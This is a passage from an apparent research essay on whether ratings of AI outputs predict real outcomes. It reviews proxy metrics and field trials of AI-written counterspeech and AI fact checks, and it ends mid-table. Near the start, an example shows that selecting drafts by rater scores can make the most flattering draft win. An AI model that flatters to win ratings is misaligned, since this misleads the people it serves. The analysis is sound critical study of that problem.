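The more serious version is that selection can change the correlation itself. Suppose that raters reward substance and flattery equally, while recipients respond well to substance and equally badly to flattery:

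rating = substance + flattery

outcome = substance − flattery

If substance and flattery vary independently, the correlation between rating and outcome is the variance of substance minus the variance of flattery, divided by their sum. Suppose that among replies written by people, substance varies a lot (variance 4) and flattery only a little (variance 1). The correlation is then (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6, and a validation study would find that the rating is a good proxy for the outcome. The developer then uses the rating to choose among a model's drafts, which are about equally substantial (variance 1) but range from curt to fawning (variance 4). Among these drafts, the correlation is −0.6. The raters and recipients have the same tastes as before, but the best-rated draft is now usually the most flattering one.

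*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from advertising. Clicks on informative advertisements probably predict purchases, because people click when they are interested in the product. Clickbait gets clicks without creating any interest, so an advertiser who judged it by clicks would be badly misled. The paper suggests measuring several things at once, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website, because it is harder for clickbait to improve them all. It makes the same argument about schools that teach to the test.

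### Evidence from persuasive messages

The closest evidence on the size of ρ for real texts comes from health and political campaigns, which have tested messages on people for decades. Campaign designers often show draft messages to members of the target audience, ask how persuasive or convincing each one is, and use the highest-rated one. Researchers call these ratings *perceived message effectiveness*. Cima and colleagues asked for a similar judgement of counterspeech, though from onlookers.

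In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which studies had measured both perceived and actual effectiveness. The message that people perceived as more effective actually was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between perceived and actual effectiveness was −0.05.

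The 58% is probably a slight underestimate, because studies measure actual effectiveness with error too. If two messages differ only a little, a study can easily rank them in the wrong order, and then a correct forecast would be counted as wrong. But correcting for this error can't turn a correlation of about zero into a strong one.

Three replies in the *Journal of Communication* defended the practice to different degrees. Joseph Cappella argued that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke pointed to public health campaigns that had worked in the real world. Seth Noar and colleagues emphasised how much the studies in the review differed in their measures and designs, and called for more research.

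Defenders of perceived effectiveness have often cited positive correlations. A 2007 meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and people's attitudes across 40 cases. Noar and colleagues later combined six studies that followed people who had seen anti-smoking messages. Those who rated the messages more effective were more likely to intend to quit (an average correlation of 0.26) and to take steps towards quitting (0.20).

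O'Keefe answers that these correlations reflect differences among people, so they have no bearing on which message to choose. A smoker who has already set a date to quit is likely to find almost any anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while one who has no intention of stopping is likely to find the same advertisement stupid. If only the first has quit six months later, perceived effectiveness will have predicted quitting even if the advertisement did nothing. This explanation fits several studies in which smokers who already wanted to quit, or had tried before, gave anti-smoking messages higher ratings.

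This objection seems right, and the error it identifies is the one the analyst made in the example of styles A and B. It shows that the usual evidence for message ratings is of the wrong kind, not that the ratings are useless. Newer evidence may be better. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of advertisements against vaping, reported in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites the trial as evidence against O'Keefe, because advertisements that participants perceived as more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. This result answers O'Keefe only to the extent that it compares advertisements rather than participants who liked them more or less.

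Professional experience doesn't seem to help people predict which messages will persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) compared how well members of the public and people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations predicted the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues. The practitioners did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). This is discouraging for ratings of counterspeech, because the experts who judged whether a reply was suitable to send were making a similar forecast.

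Ratings may predict outcomes better outside campaign messaging. Campaign messages are mostly competent, so a designer choosing between two of them has only small differences to detect. AI outputs can vary much more, and doctors can recognise the most dangerous ones without a trial. Ratings are therefore probably more predictive when the choice is between terrible and acceptable outputs than when it is between acceptable and slightly better ones. Developers of mature systems mostly face the second kind of choice.

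Designers can cheaply measure whether a message persuades people instead of asking them what is persuasive. O'Keefe's follow-up, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour in 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of the messages was strikingly similar for all three outcomes. A designer who can't wait to observe behaviour could therefore randomly assign people to messages and measure their attitudes afterwards. Their attitudes are still a proxy for behaviour, but they show how the message changed the recipients rather than what the recipients thought of the text.

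### Building a proxy from past data

Athey and colleagues developed the *surrogate index* to predict a treatment's long-term effect from several short-term measures. It requires two datasets. The first comes from a trial in which researchers know who received the treatment and have measured the short-term results, but not yet the long-term outcome. The second includes both short-term results and long-term outcomes, but need not include any information about treatment.

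In this method, researchers use the second dataset to fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from short-term results. They use the formula to predict the outcome for each trial participant, then compare the average prediction in the treatment group with that in the control group.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job assistance programme for welfare recipients in California in the late 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside had followed people for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the long-term Riverside results aside and tried to predict them. They estimated the formula from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the early quarters after the programme began.

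| Method | Estimated effect on employment over nine years |
|---|---|
| Full nine-year trial | 6.4 points |
| Surrogate index, first quarter only | 1.1 points |
| Surrogate index, first six quarters | 6.1 points |
| Assuming that the average effect over six quarters lasts | 11.7 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came very close to the result observed over nine years. Assuming that the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure, because the effect faded. The index was more accurate because it was based on how strongly early employment tends to predict later outcomes in the other counties.

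The index gives the right answer if three assumptions hold. *Unconfoundedness* means that the treatment and control groups are comparable, which randomisation ensures. *Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, which is Prentice's criterion applied to all of them together. *Comparability* means that the same short-term results predict the same long-term outcome in both datasets. Someone who uses the index because the long-term outcome is missing cannot test surrogacy or comparability.

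Athey and colleagues could test both assumptions because they had the missing data. Surrogacy clearly failed with three or fewer quarters of data but roughly held with six. Comparability failed even with six quarters, since later employment in Riverside was about 1 percentage point lower than among similar people in the other counties. This failure was small enough that the index still did well. Dropping either assumption altogether makes the method nearly useless. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without comparability, the range is from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise.

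An evaluator could use the same method for a chatbot meant to relieve depression, using symptoms, sleep and work attendance in the first month to predict symptoms after a year. Surrogacy would fail if the chatbot cheered people up for a month because it was new. These short-term measures, like those in California, describe things that happened to the participants. An expert's rating of the chatbot's messages would be a much weaker predictor.

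Technology companies have a different resource, which is a large archive of past trials. They constantly run *A/B tests*, randomised trials that compare two versions of a product. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 such tests of a recommendation system to find the combination of short-term metrics that best tracked long-term effects. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between the true effect on the long-term outcome and the measured effect on the proxy:

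quality = correlation between the true effects / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here *noise* is the error variance in one trial's estimate of the effect on the proxy, and *signal* is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from trial to trial. Suppose the true effects on the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of 0.6. If noise and signal are equal, quality is 0.6 / √2, or about 0.42. A trial with four times as many people has a quarter of the noise, which raises quality to about 0.54. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the trial. A small trial needs a metric that responds clearly to changes, while a large one can use a noisier metric that is closer to the real goal.

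The best combination had a quality of 0.30, while the three metrics it drew on scored 0.26, 0.17 and 0.03 separately. In the statistical model that Tripuraneni and colleagues use, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy gets the direction of the long-term effect right only about 60% of the time, even though it was optimised and had 307 trials behind it. A company that makes hundreds of such decisions can still profit from this small edge, but a charity choosing one chatbot has only one chance to benefit from it.

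The method also relies on the next trial resembling the past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues found no strong evidence against this for their recommendation system, but they warn that the method may not suit settings that change quickly, as AI systems often do. A proxy learned from trials of short, blunt replies may fail for a new model that writes long, charming ones, just as clicks fail as a proxy once advertisers discover clickbait.

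One safeguard is to keep measuring the real outcome even when the trial is too small to rely on it alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes how Netflix combines the real outcome with a proxy. Netflix can observe whether subscribers stay until the end of an experiment, but most product changes affect retention too little to detect, so experimenters also measure engagement, which responds more. Chou's method takes a weighted average of the estimated effects on retention and engagement, with weights learned from past experiments. Engagement gets more weight when it has tracked retention well, and less as the experiment grows. In a very large experiment it gets no weight, because experimenters can measure the effect on retention accurately without it.

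## Whether AI counterspeech reduces hateful posting

Researchers have tested counterspeech by replying to real hateful posts on Twitter (now X) and tracking the posters' later behavior. People wrote the replies in the earlier trials, so those results can serve as a benchmark for AI systems.

### Replies written by people

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, studied 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages. The researchers modelled their replies on those that charities and other organisations already send. Each user had a 20% chance of receiving each of three replies (an appeal to empathy, a warning about consequences or a humorous reply) and a 40% chance of receiving none. Appeals to empathy increased deletions of the original post by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic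 posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

Some of the same researchers ran a second trial between November 2021 and January 2022. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets, most of them probably in the United States. Three kinds of reply encouraged the sender to take the perspective of the people the tweet attacked. The first asked the sender to imagine reading the tweet as a member of that group, the second asked them to remember being attacked online themselves, and the third told them that a friend or colleague from the group found such tweets hurtful. A fourth kind only expressed disapproval, and a control group received no reply.

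In the control group, 5.1% of senders deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7% of those who received one of the perspective messages. If the messages had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000 (p = 0.003). The increase of 3.6 percentage points amounts to about one extra deletion for every 28 recipients. Among senders who received a disapproval message, 6.6% deleted their tweet, and the difference from the control group could easily be due to chance.

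The evidence that counterspeech reduced later hateful posting is weaker. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of the control group's tweets and 0.3% of tweets from people who had received a perspective message, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). The message about a hurt friend, which was the closest to the one that had worked in 2021, raised deletions by 0.12 SD, compared with 0.2 SD in 2021. Of the 418 replies that senders wrote to the counterspeech, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the xenophobic point or attacked the account that had posted the counterspeech.

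Human counterspeech therefore seems to have a small effect, with clearer evidence that it gets people to delete one tweet than that it makes them post less hate afterwards. These trials can't show whether rating the messages beforehand would have identified the better ones, because the researchers took them from charities' practice and psychological theory instead of choosing among rated drafts.

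### Replies written by Llama 3

The human-written replies were templates that didn't address most of what the person had said. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested whether an LLM could do better by responding to each post individually. Its preregistered field experiment included 2,664 X users who posted hateful content in June and July 2024.

The researchers searched X for slurs and other keywords, checked the posts by hand and randomly assigned the users who wrote them to five groups. One group received no reply. Users in the other four received a single reply that was either generic or tailored to the post, and that either appealed to empathy or warned about consequences. The researchers wrote five generic messages of each type and picked one at random. One of the warnings was that employers, relatives and friends may see what people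 post. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that is now far behind the best, wrote the tailored replies. The researchers instructed it to write two or three short, respectful sentences that explained why the post was harmful and then either showed empathy for the people the post attacked or warned the user.

All the replies came from accounts that looked like those of ordinary people. The accounts were at least three months old and also posted about such things as sunsets. The researchers then followed each author for two weeks and measured three outcomes:

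- whether the author deleted the original post
- how many hateful posts a classifier found among the author's latest posts, up to a maximum of 100
- how much the average toxicity of the author's posts had changed since the two weeks before the reply, according to Google's Perspective API, a program that scores how rude or disrespectful a text is

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in two weeks | Change in toxicity |
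|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Bär and colleagues then adjusted these figures for differences between users, such as how many followers they had and how much hate they had posted before. Generic warnings reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per person compared with no reply (p = 0.022), or about 11%. People who received tailored warnings wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received generic ones (p = 0.032). Tailored empathy raised toxicity by 2.80 percentage points compared with generic empathy (p = 0.048).

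Empathetic replies also seemed to make people less likely to delete their posts. Compared with no reply, deletions fell by 2.89 points after tailored empathy (p = 0.035) and by 2.62 points after generic empathy (p = 0.055). None of the four kinds of reply had a statistically significant effect on toxicity compared with no reply.

The word "backfire" in the title overstates most of these results. People who received tailored warnings posted about as much hate as people who received nothing (9.16 posts against 9.07). Tailored warnings look bad only when compared with generic ones. They failed to help, but there is little sign that they did harm. The best evidence of harm is that there were fewer deletions after empathetic messages than after no reply. But the drop was nearly as large when people wrote the messages, so the AI was probably not the cause.

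Which reply is best also depends on which of the three outcomes is used. Tailored empathy led to the fewest deletions and the largest rise in toxicity, but also to the second-lowest number of hateful posts, so a platform that cared only about hateful posts would still prefer it to doing nothing.

(The paper's text contains two slips. It names tailored warnings as the only kind of reply that did not reduce deletions, but the figures show that this was generic warnings. It also calls the adjusted effect of generic warnings on deletions positive while giving it as −0.83 points. Neither slip matters much, because the effect is indistinguishable from zero, with p = 0.608.)

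### Whether chance could explain the results

Bär and colleagues compared each of the four kinds of reply with no reply, and each kind of tailored reply with its generic version. That makes six comparisons on each of three outcomes, or 18 in total. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test. If none of the replies had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

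1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 18, or about 0.0028. The smallest p-value the paper reports for these comparisons is 0.022, so no result remains significant. The same is true under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Gennaro and colleagues used in their own trial. Their main result on deletions remained significant after that correction, with a corrected p-value of 0.012.

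Some of the findings may still be real. Four of the 18 p-values were below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one on average. If the tests were independent, four or more would be quite surprising. But the tests overlap, and two of the four low p-values depend on the low number of hateful posts in the generic-warning group. If people in that group happened to be about to post less hate anyway, generic warnings would look better than both no reply and tailored warnings. Adjusting for how much hate people had posted before reduces this risk but does not remove it.

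The difference between generic and tailored warnings was also not robust. It was no longer significant (p = 0.107) when the researchers allowed effects to differ between paying subscribers to X and other users.

A trial can also miss effects that are real. *Statistical power* is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Each group in this trial had about 533 people, and 7.1% of the control group deleted their posts. The smallest change in deletions that the trial had 80% power to detect was therefore about:

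2.8 × √(2 × 0.071 × 0.929 / 533) ≈ 0.044

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors a result must exceed to count as significant, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for 80% power. A reply would have had to change the deletion rate by about 4.4 percentage points, more than half its starting value, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The perspective messages in the earlier trial raised deletions by 3.6 points, an effect this study would have missed about four times in ten.

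Bär and colleagues consider low power an unlikely explanation because they had many more participants than earlier trials. But they divided their 2,664 participants among five groups. Hangartner and colleagues had just over half as many participants, with about 270 in each reply group and 540 in the control group, yet the typical error in each of Bär and colleagues' comparisons was only about 18% smaller. With the same participants in just two groups, Bär and colleagues could have detected a change of 2.8 points. Detecting a change of 2 points would take about 2,600 people per group, or 13,000 in a trial with five groups.

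The result for generic warnings has a similar problem. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.45 posts, so the trial had 80% power only for changes of about 1.3 posts or more, and the estimate was 1.03. When a trial has low power, an estimate usually has to be larger than the true effect to reach significance, so significant results tend to be exaggerated. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.15 to 1.9 fewer posts. Generic warnings may well reduce hateful posting, but probably by less than 1.03 posts.

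For tailored empathy, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.6 to 0.2 fewer deletions per 100 people. This doesn't fit with a rise like the one Gennaro and colleagues found, so something besides low power and chance probably contributed to the difference between the trials. The results for warnings are compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect on deletions.

### Why the replies may have failed

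The most obvious difference is that Hangartner and Gennaro and their colleagues ran their trials before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Bär and colleagues suggest that X has since become more hostile, so people may expect fewer repercussions for posting hate. This could explain why empathy stopped working, but it explains less clearly why warnings, which had no consistent effect in the 2021 trial, became the only approach with any sign of success. Appeals to kindness may attract ridicule on a hostile platform while the risk to someone's job stays the same, or the apparent success of warnings may have been luck.

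Tailored replies did worse than generic ones even though both went out on X in the same weeks, so a more hostile platform would not explain the difference. Bär and colleagues suspect that recipients realised an AI had written the tailored replies and felt deceived. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, from experts convened by the Bavarian research institute bidt, similarly warns that people may find such replies impersonal, manipulative or inauthentic. Bär and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the recipients in the trial whether they suspected an AI.

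A simpler possible explanation is the wording of the warnings. The generic ones were almost entirely about the author's own interests, such as job prospects and relationships. The instructions for the tailored ones required Llama to explain why the post was harmful before mentioning any consequences for the author. In one example, the reply to an insult against Islam said that such speech can lead to violence against Muslims, briefly mentioned the author's reputation and ended by calling for respect for all religions. People who had just posted the insult may have read this as more of a lecture than a warning.

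Some of the tailored warnings were also hard to take seriously. For example, someone who called a well-known investor a parasite received a warning about possible legal repercussions. Generic messages can't have this problem because they contain nothing specific to the post.

The trial can't separate these explanations. Every generic message came from a person and every tailored message came from an AI, so tailoring, AI authorship and wording all changed together. Separating them would require at least one more group that received either generic messages written by an AI or tailored messages written by people.

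The trial also cannot show whether better-rated replies worked better, because nobody scored the replies for quality or persuasiveness. Bär and colleagues did survey 500 people, but only to find out whether they recognised warnings as warnings. Participants were equally likely to recognise those written by Llama and those written by people. The researchers checked that each reply had an appropriate tone and avoided bias. The replies passed all these checks but brought no clear benefit.

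Cima and colleagues come closest to having the same idea rated. Their raters found replies slightly more persuasive in one experiment when the model knew more about the context. This result and the trial on X don't together show that ratings point in the wrong direction, because the two studies made different comparisons. Cima and colleagues compared AI replies with other AI replies and gave the model the user's comment history, whereas Bär and colleagues compared AI replies with human ones and gave the model only the post. Still, these ratings are poor evidence that tailored replies change behaviour, and the only field data on that question are discouraging.

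For a platform, the generic messages are the baseline that an AI system has to beat. They cost almost nothing to send, and someone can check all ten in a few minutes. If an AI system writes a new reply to every post, the platform has to either review the replies continually or accept mistakes, so the system would have to be clearly more effective to be worth using.

### Tone in ordinary counterspeech

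The field trials tested polite messages, but people who argue with hateful posters on their own initiative are often rude. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, examined 104 hate forums on Reddit and found that counterspeech there was on average 88% more toxic than other replies that contained no hate speech.

The study followed people whose first comment in a forum contained hate speech. It matched newcomers who received counterspeech with similar newcomers who received a different reply or none, producing 16,513 sets of three. The matching used 13 characteristics, including the comment's content and the person's earlier Reddit activity. Newcomers who received counterspeech were about 2 percentage points less likely to post in another thread in the same forum (p = 0.001). A hateful reply, which is a kind of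 welcome in these forums, made them about 3 points more likely to return.

This outcome differs from those in the field trials and is arguably important, because someone who never returns to a hate forum can't make friends there. Newcomers may also be easier to dissuade than the established posters a keyword search on X can find. But the study was not randomised, so newcomers who attract counterspeech may differ from the others in ways that the matching missed. Hickey and colleagues also can't tell whether the people who left had changed their minds or had moved to a forum where nobody argued with them. About a fifth of the replies their model labelled as counterspeech were something else, which probably makes the estimate less accurate.

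Rude counterspeech had uncertain effects on whether newcomers came back. The estimate for highly toxic counterspeech alone was far too imprecise to be useful (a 12.7-point increase, p = 0.13). The pattern within the same thread was clearer, as more toxic replies were more likely to attract toxic answers. Even among replies with low toxicity, counterspeech attracted more toxic answers than other replies did.

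The best argument for using AI in counterspeech may be that an LLM can answer its thousandth insult as calmly as its first, which few people can do. Calm replies would probably start fewer fights, although the trial on X suggests that a respectful tone is not enough to make people post less hate.

A study of German Twitter raises doubts about the value of evidence, another quality that raters reward. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* covers more than 130,000 discussions over four years from 2015. The least hate followed replies that stated a plain opinion without insults, even if they contained no facts. Sarcasm sometimes helped too, especially when organised extreme groups were present. A plain opinion would score badly for evidence under the scheme Damo and colleagues used to define effectiveness. This study was also observational, so people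 may state plain opinions mainly in discussions that are already fairly calm.

### Effects on onlookers

Even a reply that has no effect on a hateful poster could influence the other people who read it. These readers usually far outnumber the posters, and their likes help a post spread.

Gennaro and colleagues counted the likes that each xenophobic tweet received over the four weeks after their reply. Tweets in the control group averaged 1.98 likes, compared with 0.91 for tweets that drew a perspective message (p = 0.040, or 0.080 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes, so some of this difference reflects senders deleting their tweets rather than onlookers liking them less. That part is probably small, because the extra deletions would account for less than 0.1 of the missing likes if the deleted tweets would have been about as popular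 as the rest. A greater concern is that a few popular tweets can change an average this low. Retweets were also lower, but not significantly.

In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI replies had a similar effect in Poland. Over four weeks in August and September 2023, their system looked for new tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees and randomly assigned each one to receive a reply or not. For tweets in the reply group, it picked the most relevant articles from a set of 23 trusted ones, and GPT-4 used those to write a response of up to 200 characters. A person then had 45 minutes to approve or reject the response. The system posted 753 replies from an account that described itself as a bot and had no followers.

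The main outcome was a hateful tweet's new likes divided by its new views. Podolak and colleagues reported results for original tweets and for replies, using minimums of 10 and 100 new views for each.

| Hateful tweets | Likes per 100 views, no reply | Likes per 100 views, AI reply | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets, 10+ views | 3.46 | 2.66 | −23% | 0.027 |
| Original tweets, 100+ views | 3.65 | 3.37 | −8% | 0.279 |
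| Replies, 10+ views | 3.31 | 3.62 | +9% | 0.775 |
| Replies, 100+ views | 3.79 | 3.19 | −16% | 0.148 |

Podolak and colleagues emphasise the 23% drop, the only significant result of the four. Its p-value of 0.027 would not meet the Bonferroni threshold for four tests, which is 0.0125. They also give a p-value of 0.003 from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. But they resampled only the control group and treated the other group's average as exact, so this figure overstates the evidence.

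Another problem is that reviewers filtered the two groups differently after random assignment. They removed tweets that turned out not to be hateful from both groups, but they also removed 168 tweets from the reply group because of flaws in GPT-4's responses. Most of these responses were low-quality or off-topic, and some contained false statements. The control group had no responses to check, so the equivalent tweets stayed in.

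This matters because GPT-4 often went off-topic when a tweet included a video, image or link it could not interpret. The reply group therefore lost some of these tweets while the control group kept them, and tweets with videos may well attract more likes.

The 168 tweets made up about 16% of the truly hateful tweets in the reply group. If the replies had no effect and the same share applies to the original tweets in the first row of the table, the removed tweets would need nearly three times as many likes per view as the others to produce the whole 23% difference. This is possible but seems unlikely, so the rejections alone probably don't explain all of the difference.

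The groups may have differed in other ways too. Reviewers checked the control group less strictly, so it should have ended up larger, but it contained 729 tweets and the reply group contained 753. Among the original tweets with at least 10 new views, the top quarter each gained about 1,700 or more in the control group and about 600 or more in the reply group. A single reply from an account with no followers seems unlikely to cut a tweet's views by almost two-thirds. It is more likely that the control group's tweets were more popular from the start. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI replies reduce likes, and it did not measure whether the people who wrote the tweets posted less hate.

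The AI replies also seem to have prompted more discussion. Among original tweets with 10 or more views, other users posted about two and a half times as many replies per view when the bot had responded. Nobody classified these replies, so they could be support for refugees, abuse of the bot or both.

Before the trial, Podolak and colleagues had twelve people rate replies from GPT-3.5 and several older models. The raters judged 87% of GPT-3.5's replies to be on-topic. When GPT-4 came out, the researchers switched to it because other studies had found it better at language and reasoning tests. The only assessment of the replies in the trial was the reviewers' decision to approve or reject them.

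In a small laboratory study, *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected both ratings and a measure closer to behaviour for the same replies. They recruited 52 young people in China who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent when they saw it. On a simulated discussion site, each participant read eight hateful posts, each followed by a reply from a clearly labelled bot. GPT-5 had written the replies in eight styles, which varied in whether they asked a question, whether the tone was friendly or sharp, and whether they appealed to reason or emotion. Participants rated each reply. They also said, before and after reading it, how confident they felt about challenging hate and how willing they were to join the discussion.

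The ratings did not predict which replies would encourage people to act. Participants rated replies that appealed to reason as better arguments and more acceptable than emotional ones (p < 0.001 for both), but the two types did not differ detectably in their effect on participants' confidence and willingness to take part (p = 0.453). Whether a reply asked a question also affected its ratings but had no detectable effect on confidence or willingness. A developer who relied on the ratings would therefore choose reasoned replies without evidence that they bring more people into the conversation. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest difference, and people's stated intentions may not match what they would do on a real site.

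Interviews with the participants suggest why a reply's quality might not predict its effect. A good reply gave some people ideas for their own comments, but others felt that the bot had dealt with the problem and they no longer needed to. A poor reply discouraged some people, who thought they had little chance of answering a post that an AI could not, but it encouraged others. One participant told Wang and colleagues that a reply had made them want to write their own, "not because it was good, but because it missed the point".

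## Whether accurate AI fact checks improve readers' judgement

Output ratings should work better for fact-checking than for counterspeech, because a fact check's verdict is right or wrong. An evaluator can collect headlines that professionals have already checked, ask an AI system about each one and count the correct answers. The downstream outcome is whether readers get better at telling true claims from false ones.

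Researchers call the ability to tell true headlines from false ones *discernment*, and measure it as belief in true headlines minus belief in false ones. Suppose readers believe 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, so their discernment is 30 points. A fact-checking tool then makes them more suspicious of all headlines, and they believe only 50% of true ones and 20% of false ones. Their discernment is still 30 points, but researchers who measured only belief in false headlines would conclude that the tool had worked.

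### The ChatGPT headline trial

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested a now outdated version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 and could not search the web. In January 2023 the researchers showed it 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true, and asked whether each was likely to be true.

They then recruited 2,159 Americans. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. In each half, some people saw only the headlines, some always saw ChatGPT's answer underneath, some could click to see it, and some saw a fact check written by a person.

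ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its answers did not improve readers' discernment. Among people who always saw the answers, discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the control group, with a plausible range from 10 points lower to 1 point higher. Among people who could choose whether to see them, discernment hardly differed from the control group's. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points. They also raised discernment in sharing by 9 points, while ChatGPT's checks hardly changed it.

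ChatGPT's answers to the true headlines were much worse than the 90% suggests:

| | ChatGPT called it true | Unsure | ChatGPT called it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Some of these answers made readers' judgement worse. Compared with the control group, belief in a true headline fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT called it false, and belief in a false headline rose by 9.12 points when ChatGPT was unsure about it. Readers may have taken "it is possible, but I have no information" as mild support. The rise comes from only two headlines, so it could reflect something peculiar to those headlines.

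DeVerna and colleagues' comparison of human and ChatGPT fact checks can't show whether readers care who wrote them. The researchers added the human group a year later, at the request of reviewers, so participants were not randomly assigned to see a human check or one from ChatGPT. The human checks were all correct, opened with a plain verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT's were vague and often unhelpful. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed an attention check, which was at least half of the people in every group with a recorded failure rate.

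### What a fuller accuracy score would have predicted

The 90% figure is not a good summary of ChatGPT's accuracy, because a system that called every headline false would identify 100% of the false ones. ChatGPT's accuracy across all 40 headlines depends on whether "unsure" answers count as wrong. If they do, it got 21 of 40 right, or about 52%, the figure that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use in *Beyond AI advice*. Excluding them gives 21 of 25, or 84%. When DeVerna and colleagues made a 2024 version of ChatGPT answer only "true" or "false", it scored 63%, or 65% when it also had to give a reason.

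Readers also had the most to gain on the true headlines. Human fact checks raised belief in true headlines by about 16 points but left belief in false ones largely unchanged, even though every verdict was correct. The 90% therefore came from the false half of the headlines, where even perfect checks made little difference. This fits the meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which found that people in such studies lean towards doubting news in general, and more so when a headline comes with a picture and an opening sentence, as most did in this trial.

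A fuller score would thus have warned that ChatGPT could do little for true headlines and might damage belief in some of them. It still would not have predicted the overall result. Consider a reader who believes 60% of true headlines and 20% of false ones without help, a gap close to the control group's 39 points. This reader accepts every clear verdict from ChatGPT and ignores the unsure ones:

- True headlines believed: 3 confirmed, plus 60% of the 13 unsure ones, which makes 10.8 of 20, or 54%.
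- False headlines believed: 20% of the 2 unsure ones, which makes 0.4 of 20, or 2%.

Discernment would rise from 40 points to 52, but in the trial it did not, mainly because readers didn't act on the correct "false" verdicts. After adjustment for age and education, people who always saw ChatGPT's answers believed false headlines 3.5 points more often than the control group did, a difference that could easily be chance.

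Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance across ten datasets, including this one. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, and they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong. Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately, then asking a second person when the two disagree. In simulations based on the recorded answers, this beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Because the method sometimes requires a second person, it could work in a newsroom but not for someone scrolling through posts alone.

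### Trials with newer models

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 later models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Standard models did poorly, with average F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Reasoning hardly helped, and web search helped moderately. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose to 0.90. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the higher score mostly shows that a model can find and use an existing answer. None of these models is newer than early 2025.

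*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) measured both the accuracy of a more recent system and readers' reactions to it. The researchers gave GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, a web search tool and told it to open with a verdict and cite sources. In two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with the chatbot and then rated their trust again. The chatbot correctly labelled 80–91% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones, depending on the study and on which news outlets it could search.

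| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
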